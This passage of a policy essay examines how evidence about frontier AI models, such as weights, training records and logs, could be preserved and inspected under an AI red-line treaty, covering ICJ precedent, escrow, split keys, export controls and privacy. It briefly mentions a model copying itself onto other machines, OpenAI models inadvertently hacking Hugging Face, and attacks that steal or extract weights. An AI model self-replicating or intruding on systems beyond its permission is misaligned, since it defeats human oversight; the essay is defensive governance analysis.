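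The convention's definition of computer data includes programs and would easily cover weights. The larger obstacle is that the convention serves criminal investigations, while a state's ordinary breach of a treaty is not a crime and a panel is not a law enforcement authority. If members made crossing a red line an offence in their own law, a prosecutor in one country could ask another country to preserve checkpoints held there. That country may still refuse on grounds such as national security. The procedure also applies only to data that already exist, so it would not make a developer start logging customers who have zero retention.

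The newer UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, copies most of this procedure in Articles 25 and 42. It could eventually matter more for AI because China signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, although the United States did not. Its rules on sharing electronic evidence extend beyond cybercrime to any serious crime, defined as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. Lawmakers who wanted the convention to cover breaches of red lines would need to set a maximum sentence at least that long. The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect and appears not to have them yet.

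### When the evidence is missing

American courts can punish a party that destroys evidence, but the ICJ cannot fine anyone. If a state refuses to produce a document, Article 49 of the ICJ's Statute only lets the Court take "formal note" of the refusal. The Court can still draw conclusions from the missing evidence, but it has used this power sparingly.

*Corfu Channel* (1949) arose after two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters and 44 sailors died. Britain could not prove who laid the mines, because any evidence was in Albania. The judges reasoned that a state in this position may rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence, if the inferences leave "no room" for reasonable doubt. Albania had watched the channel closely from lookout posts on the coast, so the judges concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without its knowledge. They held Albania responsible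 for failing to warn the ships.

A government that controls the only data centre where a model was trained is in a position similar to Albania's. If compute records showed that a huge training run took place in a guarded state facility, a panel could infer that officials knew about it, but inferring what the model learned would be a much bigger step.

The same judgment also shows how secrecy can keep evidence from a court. The Court asked Britain for its naval orders for the voyage, and Britain refused, citing naval secrecy. The judges drew no conclusion from the refusal beyond what the ships' behaviour already suggested.

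The ICJ was just as restrained in *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007). Serbia had given minutes of its Supreme Defence Council to the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, with parts blacked out in the public version. Bosnia believed the hidden passages would show how far Serbia had controlled the forces that committed genocide at Srebrenica, and it asked the ICJ to demand the full text. The majority declined, partly because Bosnia already had a great deal of other evidence. It said only that it had noted Bosnia's suggestion that the Court could draw its own conclusions. It then found that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide but had not committed it. Vice-President Al-Khasawneh dissented, arguing that the Court should have required the documents or drawn inferences from their absence.

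The ICJ majority was cautious because it required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity against a state, and a missing document rarely provides that. An allegation that a state crossed an AI red line would also be grave, so a panel that followed the ICJ would probably hesitate to find a breach based on missing records alone.

A preservation order can make missing logs stronger evidence of a breach. Suppose that, without an order, the relevant logs would be missing in every case where the developer was guilty and in 90% of cases where it was innocent, because both delete logs after 30 days. A panel that put the chance of a breach at 20% should raise it only to about 22% on learning that the logs are missing. Now suppose that an order was in force from the start, that 40% of guilty developers would destroy the logs anyway, and that only 2% of innocent ones would lose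 them by accident. The panel should then raise its estimate from 20% to about 83%. These percentages are invented, and 83% is not conclusive. But even an order that a determined state ignores can make missing evidence informative, provided the order is early and precise enough for accidental losses to be rare.

### What a red-line treaty would have to include

The ICJ can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, usually through a clause in a treaty. Of the two countries with the most advanced AI developers, China rejected the clause giving the court jurisdiction under the Genocide Convention, and the United States requires its separate consent to each case. If the red-line treaty allowed similar exceptions, both countries could join it and still avoid every preservation order. States that won't accept a ruling on whether they broke the treaty might accept a narrower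 power to order sealed copies, since such an order doesn't determine whether they broke it.

The treaty should also let the panel act before the parties have tried to settle. Under the racial discrimination convention, a state can go to the ICJ only over a dispute that negotiation or the convention's own procedures have not settled. If the treaty had the same rule, six weeks of talks would be long enough for all the logs in the invented case to be lost.

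Any member should be able to complain, whether or not it suffered harm. In 2022 the ICJ let The Gambia's case against Myanmar proceed, although The Gambia had not itself been harmed, because all members of the Genocide Convention share an interest in preventing genocide. A model that copies itself onto other machines may not harm any particular country at first, so without a similar rule there might be no country entitled to request an order.

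Since private companies train most large models, the treaty must make states responsible for what those companies do. The two 2021 cases offer a model. The ICJ ordered Armenia to prevent incitement to racial hatred by "organizations and private persons in its territory", and the underlying convention requires each member to stop discrimination by any person or group. The Myanmar order was narrower. According to Fietta's *ICJ indicates provisional measures in The Gambia v Myanmar*, the ban on genocidal acts extended to armed units that Myanmar supported and to people under its control, direction or influence. An independent company in California is not obviously under its government's control in that sense. A red-line treaty should therefore require every member to pass a law that lets a national authority order a developer or cloud company to preserve files within hours of a request from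 the panel. Without such a law, a government could truthfully reply that it had asked the company to preserve the files but had no power to compel it.

A treaty needs a separate clause on national security, because Australia, Britain and Serbia all relied on some form of secrecy and governments that use AI for defence will do the same. The clause could let a state restrict who inspects a sealed copy on security grounds but still require the state to make one. Some governments would refuse even this arrangement for a military model, and red lines on military uses might then have to depend on weaker evidence.

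Enforcement would still be weak. The ICJ's provisional measures go automatically to the UN Security Council, as the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *World Court Orders Myanmar to Take Immediate Action to Prevent Genocide* (2020) notes. But The Nation Thailand expected China and Russia to veto any serious action against Myanmar, and in an AI case the accused state could itself hold a veto. Treaty members could agree on smaller penalties that need no Security Council vote, such as suspending AI chip exports to a state that ignores a preservation order.

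One more provision, modelled on the IIMM, could create a permanent custodian before any dispute arises. The IIMM was already working when The Gambia sued, had its own methods and staff, and did not give either side its whole collection. The IIMM has no right to require deposits from unwilling holders, and an AI custodian would need one. The custodian could normally hold only hashes and dates, and request the files themselves only after a credible complaint.

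### What the drafts say about weights

No treaty in force contains most of this. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires members to ensure that relevant information about certain AI systems is documented. Members settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and they need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security.

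Unofficial proposals go further in controlling AI, but they concentrate on preventing dangerous training and include little about proving later that it happened. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews many of them and proposes a treaty of its own. Models trained with more than a set amount of computation would undergo audits, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, published a draft agreement in November 2025 that would limit the scale of training and verify compliance by tracking chips and checking their use. Preserving weights during a dispute does not appear to be central to either proposal.

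The thresholds would also determine whose records a treaty covers. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compare, the lowest limit is 10²¹ operations and the highest starting threshold is 10²⁵, ten thousand times more. Training computation is commonly estimated at six operations per parameter for each token of data. If the invented model used all of its trillion parameters for every token and trained on 15 trillion tokens, it would need about 9 × 10²⁵ operations and exceed every starting threshold. But many large models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. If this one used 32 billion, the total would be about 3 × 10²⁴, and a treaty with the highest threshold might not require its developer to keep anything. A duty to preserve evidence should have a lower threshold than a duty to undergo audits, because preservation costs much less.

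Under some proposals, companies would never hold the weights of the most powerful models, so they would have none to surrender. Tolga Bilge's treaty would reserve training above 10²³ operations for a joint international laboratory, and Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose a similar consortium above 10²⁴. This would simplify international access to the weights. But if someone accused the laboratory itself of crossing a red line, it would be holding the evidence in its own case, so it would need an outside custodian as much as any company does.

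Deletion is the most delicate issue because, like retraining a faulty model, it could protect the public but destroy evidence. Bilge's proposal would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, and a natural way to enforce such a ban is to delete any model trained in breach of it. A government that expected an investigation could delete the weights first and claim it was complying promptly. A treaty that allows or requires deletion should therefore forbid it until the custodian has a verified sealed copy, or until the panel has decided in writing that the model is too dangerous for anyone to keep.

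## Does holding a copy of the weights create a security risk?

Every sealed copy is another set of weights that somebody could steal, so a developer has good grounds to object to making one. A thief who can't get into the developer's data centre can try the custodian instead. A single custodian for a whole treaty might hold models from several rival companies, and one break-in could expose all of them. Thieves would probably want these models most, because each would be held because of a credible allegation that it was dangerous.

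A theft of the weights would be permanent. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that thieves could remove a model's safeguards and redistribute the unrestricted version at scale. Tribunals may not be safe places to keep weights. The International Criminal Court disclosed attacks on its computer systems in 2023 and 2025, and described the first as espionage.

A copy adds risk. The amount depends on who holds the copy, in what form and for how long, and on how well the developer guards the original.

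### What developers achieve today

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed a scale of five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* summarises each level by the attackers it would probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it would probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
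| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as major intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Plausibly, most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

Developers don't publish the security levels they have reached. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that security varies across the industry and may not stop sophisticated attackers. Some developers had committed to protecting weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public commitment. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covered attacks by criminal groups, corporate spies and employees, as well as untargeted hacking by states, which is roughly SL3. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard later to protect against states that deliberately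 target it. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, a speaker said that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops.

SL5 is still a goal. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is an early attempt to write down what SL5 requires, and it cites US government rules for rooms that hold classified information. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national programme to reach that level.

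According to the *International AI Safety Report*, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights as of December 2025. That is only mildly reassuring, because a developer may never notice that someone has copied its weights.

A custodian should be at least as secure as the developer, or the copy becomes the easier target. A forensics firm that normally images laptops for courts would probably not be secure enough to hold a frontier model. The custodian also has to avoid weakening the developer's defences. *Verifying LLM Inference* describes a system that checks what leaves the servers and aims to slow a covert theft of weights from minutes or hours to days or years. A developer with such a system should not open a fast network connection to the custodian just to send 2 terabytes. Copying the files to an encrypted drive inside the data centre and carrying the drive out is safer.

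Training records pose a different problem because a preservation order could gather much of a developer's know-how in one place. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) observes that this know-how is normally scattered across code, documents, messages and people's heads, so nobody can steal it as a single file. The custodian should store training records apart from the weights and under a different key, so that a thief who gets one does not also get the other.

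### A toy calculation

The percentages here are invented, because nobody has a reliable yearly figure for the theft of weights. Suppose that thieves have a 2% chance of stealing the original in any year and a 1% chance of stealing an independent copy. The copy has the lower figure because nobody needs to run it, so it can stay off every network. The chance of at least one theft in a year is

1 − (0.98 × 0.99) = 0.0298, or about 3%.

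Over two years, the risk is 5.9% with a sealed copy, compared with 4.0% for the original alone. On these figures, a case that lasts one year adds about one percentage point of risk, and each further year adds nearly another. If the developer has already published the weights, a sealed copy adds no risk.

"Independent" means that a break-in at one place does not make a break-in at the other more likely. If the developer and the custodian rely on the same cloud company or security software, one flaw could expose both copies. If the yearly risks stayed at 2% and 1%, an overlap would slightly lower the combined risk, to 2% at the least, because some thieves would take both copies, which counts as one loss of the model. But a shared weakness would probably raise the individual risks too. A custodian's staff may also hold passwords or plans that help a thief reach the original. If that raised the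 original's risk from 2% to 3%, the combined risk would be about 4%.

Keeping many models in one central store would make losses rarer but larger, with less effect on the average. Ten separate custodians, each holding one model with a 1% annual risk of losing it, would lose a tenth of a model a year on average. One store holding all ten at the same risk would have the same average loss, but it would lose all ten at once. Its risk might also be higher than 1%, because the larger prize would justify a much more expensive attack, though ten developers' fees could pay for better security than any small custodian could afford. Whether the risk rose or fell, a separate key for each model would limit the damage.

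The risks could also rise while a case is under way, so a custodian that was secure enough on the day of the order may need to improve its defences before the decision. In July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts model files for many developers (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The next month OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

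### Four ways to hold the copy

The simplest design is to let the developer seal a copy on its own premises and give the panel a hash of it. OpenAI did something similar with the model in METR's investigation. This avoids creating a new site to guard or giving outsiders the weights. The main weakness is that the developer could destroy the drive and claim that it failed.

The state where the developer is based could hold the copy instead. A government may have vaults and guards that few private firms can match, but it may also want the model for its own intelligence service or army. If it made a working copy, the developer would probably never find out. It might also side with the developer and let the evidence disappear.

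A neutral escrow agent has less reason to favour either side. But if the agent can read the files, it or a dishonest employee can also copy them. If the treaty uses one agent for every case, that agent also keeps a central store that thieves would want to attack.

The fourth design encrypts the copy and divides the key among several parties that don't hold the files, so no one can read the copy without obtaining both the files and the key.

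| Design | Theft by outsiders | Tampering by the developer | Misuse by the custodian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed in place, hash lodged | Adds little risk beyond the developer's own | The hash reveals changes but can't prevent deletion | No outside custodian to misuse it |
| Held by the host state | Can be very secure, but rival states will want it | Good protection, unless the state sides with the developer | Poor protection |
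| Held by a neutral escrow agent | Depends on the agent, and worse if it holds many models | Good protection | Depends on contracts and audits if the agent has the key |
| Encrypted, key split | Best protection, since a thief needs the files and enough of the key | Good protection if someone else holds the files | Best protection, since no single party can open them |

A split key doesn't determine where the encrypted files are stored, so the panel can combine it with any of the other three. In the invented case, the escrow agent could hold one encrypted copy and the developer another. A second encrypted copy adds much less risk than a second readable one, and it protects the evidence against fire, failed drives and sabotage.

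### Splitting the key among five parties

In a three-of-five split, any three parties can recover the key, but two cannot. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. It works because three points determine a parabola (a curve whose equation has an x² term but no higher power), while infinitely many pass through any two.

1. A computer generates a random key and uses it to encrypt the weights. A real key is an enormous number, but suppose that it is 7.
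2. The computer picks a random parabola that has the value 7 at x = 0, such as f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x².
3. It calculates five points on the curve, which are the shares: f(1) = 12, f(2) = 21, f(3) = 34, f(4) = 51 and f(5) = 72.
4. Each party receives one share. The computer then erases the key and the equation.
5. To open the copy, three parties combine their shares. With the first three, the sum is f(0) = 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Any other three shares give the same answer through a slightly different sum.

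Two parties with the shares 12 and 21 could draw a parabola through their points for any key they guessed. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, so two shares reveal nothing about the key. The shares are tiny because they encode the key, not the 2 terabytes of weights.

The five parties in the invented case could be the developer, its home state, the complaining state, the panel and a technical institute in a third country. The developer and a friendly home state could not open the copy by themselves. They also could not block the panel by withholding or losing their shares, because the other three parties could still open it. Requiring all five shares would make unauthorised opening harder, but losing one share would make the evidence permanently unreadable.

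Suppose, again with invented figures, that thieves have a 5% chance a year of obtaining any one share. If the five holders are independent, the chance that thieves get three or more in a year is about 0.12%, and they would still need the encrypted files. But if all five holders use the same type of storage device, and it has a 1% chance of a flaw that exposes every share, that chance rises to about 1.1%. Most of the benefit comes from independence, so the holders should use different equipment and employ different people, preferably in different countries.

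The key is most exposed when it exists in one piece. This happens on the first day, when the computer generates it, and whenever the panel lets experts test the model. Both sides' experts should watch each time, and the computer should have no network connection. On the first day, the experts should also recover the key from three of the shares, decrypt the copy and check that its hash matches the one lodged. Otherwise a developer could supply useless shares or encrypt the wrong files, and nobody would find out until a year later.

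### Copies that stay sealed for years

Some cases last much longer than a year. The Gambia waited about seven years for its judgment against Myanmar, and a copy sealed for that long would depend on encryption chosen at the start.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, rather than several years later as they had planned.

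Outsiders have had to guess which cryptographic algorithms are affected. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) studied the algorithms that the US National Security Agency told organisations to look for. He inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure many internet connections and digital signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. NIST had not named any algorithm by 4 December, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026).

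Someone could steal the encrypted files of a sealed copy now and wait until they can be decrypted. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin calls this "harvest now, decrypt later" in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), and notes that the NSA has secrets it wants to protect for 75 years or more. Weights probably don't need protection for that long, because a model that leads the field today may be unremarkable in five years. But if the allegation concerns a rare and dangerous ability, such as designing a weapon, the weights could stay sensitive for longer than the model is commercially useful.

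Elliptic curves matter less for a sealed copy than for a website. People usually encrypt a large file with a symmetric cipher, most often AES, which uses a secret key. They then use a public-key method, such as one based on elliptic curves, to protect that key on its way to the recipient. If Valsorda is right, the weakness is in the public-key method, so a custodian who encrypts the weights with AES and delivers the shares by hand would avoid it. A custodian who sends the shares over an ordinary internet connection might not.

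The split would also stay secure despite advances in mathematics or computing, because two shares contain no information about the key. AES does not have that guarantee, and in July 2026 researchers using one of Anthropic's models found a better attack on a reduced version of it, though Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the attack did not affect systems in use.

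The custodian therefore needs to be able to change the encryption during a case. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, recommends choosing the highest security level available, combining methods with different mathematical foundations, and designing systems so that each method can be replaced quickly. This advice suits long storage, although the group was responding to a separate Anthropic result about the mathematics behind some of the new standards, a result it considered far from a practical attack. The custodian of a sealed copy could encrypt the already encrypted files again with a newer cipher and split the new key too, without decrypting the first layer.

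Re-encrypting the files later can't protect a copy that a thief has already taken, so even files that nobody can currently read need guards, locks and offline storage. If the digital signatures on the custody records became forgeable, a dishonest party could produce a false record that appeared to date from the first day. The custodian should renew the signatures with a newer method while the old ones are still trustworthy, and several parties should keep their own dated lists of the hashes.

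### Sending weights abroad

The panel might want a custodian in a neutral country, but export rules could prevent this. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a control that would have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies from close allies. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the wider set of rules that included this control and would not enforce them. No replacement that specifically covers weights appears to have taken effect since.

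Even the original rule would probably not have applied to the invented model, whose training took at most about 9 × 10²⁵ operations by the earlier estimate. But the next generation of models could exceed the rule's threshold, and a government could introduce a new control during a case. Other American rules already restrict exports to sanctioned countries and for certain military uses. They can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export, so bringing the panel's experts to the weights would not always avoid the restrictions.

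Encryption may also help with export controls. Since 2016, US rules have not counted a transfer of unclassified technology or software as an export if it is end-to-end encrypted to a set standard and not deliberately stored in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. A sealed copy of the weights might qualify. But the exemption depends on no third party receiving the means of decryption, and a regulator could treat the holders of key shares as third parties. Giving foreigners enough shares to open the copy could itself be an export.

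The panel could avoid much of this by keeping the encrypted copy in the developer's country and giving no more than two shares to holders abroad. Foreign holders could not open the copy without help from inside the country, but that country's government could block the panel by ordering the three holders there to refuse. Treaty members could remove this dilemma by agreeing in advance to license every transfer to the official custodian.

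### When the model itself is what the rule forbids

Domestic regulators, as well as a treaty, could require a developer to destroy a model that the panel wants kept. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already imposes such remedies. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, a photo storage company that it accused of misleading users about facial recognition. Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with those users' photos. A 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had a similar requirement.

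The FTC aims to stop a company from profiting from data it should not have used. A sealed copy is compatible with that aim because the company can't run or sell it. Some FTC privacy orders already let a company keep data it would otherwise have to delete if the law requires the data to be kept, including as evidence in a pending lawsuit. A deletion order for a model could include the same exception if the copy goes to a custodian.

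Under American copyright law, a court can impound infringing copies while a case is pending, but can order their destruction only as part of a final judgment. The New York Times wanted OpenAI's logs preserved, and its original complaint also asked the court to destroy the models that contain its articles. These requests are compatible if the destruction happens only after the case is decided.

The timing argument is weaker when the model is dangerous merely because it exists. If the developer deletes the original to protect the public, the sealed copy becomes the only one left to steal. In the toy calculation, keeping that copy would then raise the yearly risk from zero to 1%, which may be too high for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people.

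Police who seize a tonne of cocaine can destroy most of it and keep a few grams for the laboratory. Weights can't be sampled this way, because a small part of a model won't run and so can't be tested for the forbidden behaviour. But if a suspicious model appeared later, experts could compare the fragment with the same part of that model's weights and judge whether the new model was a modified version of the deleted one.

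For an extremely dangerous model, the panel could have the tests done early and then delete the copy. Experts from both sides would agree on the tests, run them together on an isolated machine and sign the results. If the risk of theft is 1% a year and the testing takes a month, the risk over that month is less than 0.1%. The panel would keep the results, the hashes, the training records that are safe to hold and perhaps a fragment of the weights. Once the copy was deleted, the panel could not repeat a test on appeal or investigate a question that nobody had thought of during that month.

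The panel should ask independent experts whether a model is too dangerous to keep, rather than rely on the developer's word. If the experts need to run the model to find out, that is another reason to make the copy first.

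## How can trade secrets and users' privacy be protected?

Secrets can also leak through people the panel allows to examine a preserved copy. If the complaining state's experts test the invented model for a month, they may learn things its developer spent years finding out. If they read its logs, they will also learn about people who have never heard of the case.

### What could leak, and to whom

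A weights file usually lists the name and dimensions of each block of weights. An engineer could work out much of the model's architecture from that list, such as how many layers it has and how wide they are. Training records reveal more because they include failed experiments, which could save a rival months of trial and error.

| Material | What it would give away | Who would want it |
|---|---|---|
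| Readable weights | The architecture and a working copy of the model | Rivals and foreign states |
| Training code, settings and failed runs | How to build a similar model | Rivals and foreign states |
| Lists of data sources | Where the data came from, and whether the developer had the right to use them | Rivals and copyright owners |
| System prompts and filters | How the safeguards work | People who want to get around them |
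| Logs | Private conversations and customers' business secrets | Litigants, employers and blackmailers |

Revealing the data sources can be expensive. O'Brien and Noveck (2026) note in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* that Anthropic agreed to pay book authors $1.5 billion for training on pirated works. A developer could reasonably fear that an expert looking for evidence of self-copying would instead find evidence for a copyright suit.

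### Deciding on custody before access

The custodian of an encrypted copy can learn little more than the number of files and their sizes, whereas everyone who takes part in an inspection sees the contents. The panel can therefore follow the English imaging orders and seal a copy on fairly thin evidence, but it should require much better reasons before letting anyone open it. Jayashree Mitra, a commercial litigator, called preservation itself "not that controversial" in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Case Amplifies Legal Tension Between Discovery, Privacy* (2025). She suggested dealing with privacy at the later stage, by limiting who may see the data or reviewing the data where they are stored.

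Sealing works better for weights than for logs, because keeping a sealed copy of a conversation that a user asked to delete breaks a promise to that user, even if nobody reads it. The panel therefore needs a stronger reason to seal users' logs than to seal weights.

### Lawyers-only orders and confidentiality rings

In American litigation, a protective order limits who may see confidential evidence, what they may use it for, and when they must return or destroy it. Under the strictest terms, often called "attorneys' eyes only", a company's outside lawyers and approved experts can read a rival's documents but its executives can't. In England, lawyers call the group with access a confidentiality ring, and judges are reluctant to exclude a party completely from seeing documents that could decide its case. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets requires the group to include at least one person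 from each party as well as the lawyers.

These arrangements depend on people being careful. During the patent war between Apple and Samsung, Samsung's law firm sent its client an expert's report without blacking out all the confidential terms of Apple's licences, and the terms reached dozens of Samsung employees. In 2014 a judge made the firm pay the costs this had caused Apple and its licensing partner Nokia, but no order could undo the disclosure.

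People can't forget trade secrets they have seen, which is a bigger problem with AI experts than with lawyers. A lawyer who reads a training recipe probably can't use it, but many of the people able to assess a frontier model work for a developer, have just left one or hope to join one. In patent cases, American courts sometimes temporarily bar anyone who has seen a rival's technical secrets from helping to draft patents in the same field. The panel could similarly bar its experts from building competing models for a year, though it would have to pay them well to accept.

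Some courts let the secret material leave the developer's premises under such an order. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes a case in which a court ordered a developer to hand over training data and told the parties to file their security protocol under seal. Handing over a dataset is already risky, and handing over a frontier model's weights would usually be reckless because the recipient would have the whole product.

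### Neutral experts

The panel could instead appoint its own experts, who would examine the model and report only their conclusions. Perhaps three or four people would learn the secrets, and none of them would work for the complainant. But neither side could check the work directly, so both would argue about who should do it. In 1997 the judge in a US government case against Microsoft appointed the law professor Lawrence Lessig to examine the technical issues. Microsoft accused him of bias, citing an email in which he had complained about its browser. An appeals court ended the appointment the next year because the judge had delegated too much of the case to him.

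Each side's specialists could propose tests and see the test code and raw scores, while only the neutral experts would have access to the model. This would let the specialists spot a badly designed test without learning how the developer built the model.

### The inspection room in San Francisco

OpenAI's opponents in court have inspected its secret training data in a supervised room since 2024. Their experience is the best available guide to how such a room works in an AI case.

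A group of writers suing OpenAI in California, including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, agreed with the company in September 2024 on terms for inspecting its training data. Futurism described this as the first time OpenAI had let outsiders view that data. Under the terms quoted in Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024), visitors had to show identification and sign a log and a non-disclosure agreement. They worked at OpenAI's office on a computer with no network connection and had to leave their own electronics outside. They could take notes but could not copy training data into them. A magistrate judge adopted the terms, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024).

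The publishers suing in New York got a similar arrangement, which the parties called the sandbox. By the News Plaintiffs' account, OpenAI said at a hearing on 12 September 2024 that it had no efficient tools for searching its training data. It proposed that the publishers search the data themselves, on OpenAI's laptops, in a single room in San Francisco. Magistrate Judge Wang called this "a very, very tightly controlled environment" and asked why it would be more efficient than having OpenAI search the data, but she ordered the arrangement.

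The two law firms representing the Times and the Daily News had no offices in the city, so their lawyers and experts flew across the country to use the room. They complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They also said OpenAI had refused to install some of the software they had supplied in advance and had shut down searches in progress.

The erasure of the publishers' programs and search results, described earlier, happened on 14 November on one of two virtual machines (computers simulated in software), according to a letter quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*. The publishers did not accuse OpenAI of erasing the data deliberately. OpenAI recovered much of it, but not the folder structure and file names, and the publishers said they could not rely on the data without them. OpenAI blamed a change the Times had asked for, and said the publishers had wrongly been storing their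 results on a temporary drive.

The two accounts conflict less than the tone of the filings suggests. The publishers had kept important work on a machine that their opponent controlled, and a single maintenance job spoiled it. They then spent another three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run for them.

Visitors also had trouble knowing what was on the machines. In May 2026, after fighting for months against handing over the larger Project Giraffe collection, OpenAI told the publishers that the collection had been available on their inspection machine since April 2025. The News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI either put it there by accident or buried it. OpenAI had also told them that it had no documentation explaining every field in its conversation logs.

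A panel could keep the locked room but put a neutral administrator in charge of the machines. The administrator would install the agreed software before the first visit and back up the inspectors' work every night in a form that only the inspectors could open. Having a neutral administrator would also stop the developer from watching what its opponents search for, which can reveal their case. The developer should supply an index describing every file.

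Laptops could not run the invented model. Its 2 terabytes of weights alone would fill the memory of 25 processors with 80 gigabytes each, and answering questions would take more. The "room" would therefore have to include a closed-off part of a data centre, which is another reason to have someone neutral run it.

### Asking questions without opening the files

Under query-only access, inspectors would send prompts to a model and see its answers, or send search terms to an archive of logs and see the matches, but they couldn't open the model or the archive.

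Even a model's answers can reveal its secrets. In 2024 a team led by Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, used ordinary API queries to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. The team also worked out the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had not disclosed. OpenAI then changed its API to make the attack harder. Inspectors could also use a model's answers to train an imitation, so the panel should limit the number of queries and record them. The developer could cheat by connecting the inspectors to a different model, though the authenticity tests described earlier might detect this.

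How well query-only access to logs works depends on who runs the searches. Under a sampling protocol in *Daily News LP v. Microsoft*, OpenAI had to anonymise two samples of five million rows of conversation data and run the keyword searches itself. This kept the text away from the publishers, but they had to trust OpenAI's searches.

A stricter kind of check returns only a fixed result, such as "yes", "no" or a count. Each yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and the invented model's weights contain about 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so a thousand answers could not reveal any useful part of the weights, though they could easily reveal a small secret. For example, a rival could find out what share of the training data was computer code, to the nearest 0.1%, by asking ten questions about whether the share was above or below some figure, because ten answers can distinguish 2¹⁰, or 1,024,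 possibilities. The panel therefore has to approve each question as well as limit the number.

Counts can expose people in the same way. Suppose one search finds 41 users who asked about a disease, and the same search without a town's mayor finds 40. Anyone who sees both counts can tell that the mayor asked about the disease. Statistical agencies deal with this by withholding counts for small groups or adding small random errors, and a custodian of logs could do the same.

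A result-only check is also hard to question. If the program reports that the training data contain no examples of self-copying, the complainant can't tell whether there are none or the program searched for the wrong thing. The panel should first try the program on test data in which a neutral expert has planted examples.

### OpenAI's case for its users' privacy

When the New York court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI (2025) called it one of the largest transfers of private information a US district court had ever ordered. The company mainly argued that de-identification has limits. The process removes names, contact details and identifying numbers, but a conversation about someone's immigration status or trading strategy is still private without them.

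The remaining details can also identify the person. OpenAI gave the example of AOL, which in 2006 published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names. Two New York Times reporters identified one of those users from her searches.

OpenAI also accused the court of a double standard. The Times had so far avoided handing over its own staff's conversations with OpenAI's models, partly by claiming a reporter's right to protect confidential material. ChatGPT's users could not make a similar objection because they were not parties to the case. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) complained that nobody had notified them. It referred to 20 million users, but the order covered 20 million conversations.

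OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample with keywords and n-gram matching, which looks for runs of words that also appear in an article, and hand over only the matches. The publishers estimated that this would produce 200 to 1,200 conversations. OpenAI would use classifiers, programs that sort conversations into categories, to produce statistics about the rest without showing anyone the text. Wang had already told the parties to use classifiers for the API logs.

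### The courts' answer

The courts rejected that proposal. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider, Wang relied on three safeguards: the sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would de-identify it, and a protective order limited its use. Judge Stein agreed that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, in a ruling quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

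OpenAI had relied on *SEC v. Rajaratnam* (2010), in which an appeals court overturned an order to disclose thousands of wiretapped conversations. Stein thought that people who chose to type into ChatGPT had a weaker claim to privacy than people the government had secretly recorded, perhaps illegally. He also held that conversations unrelated to the publishers' articles were relevant, because OpenAI's fair use defence depends partly on what people ordinarily do with ChatGPT.

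The relevance point is good, since OpenAI could hardly rely on how most people use ChatGPT while its opponents had no way to check. Letting the holder run the searches is also open to objection because, as Data Privacy + Security Insider points out, whoever controls the search tools and matching rules also controls what the other side finds. The publishers had particular reason to worry about this because they already doubted what OpenAI had told them about its ability to search.

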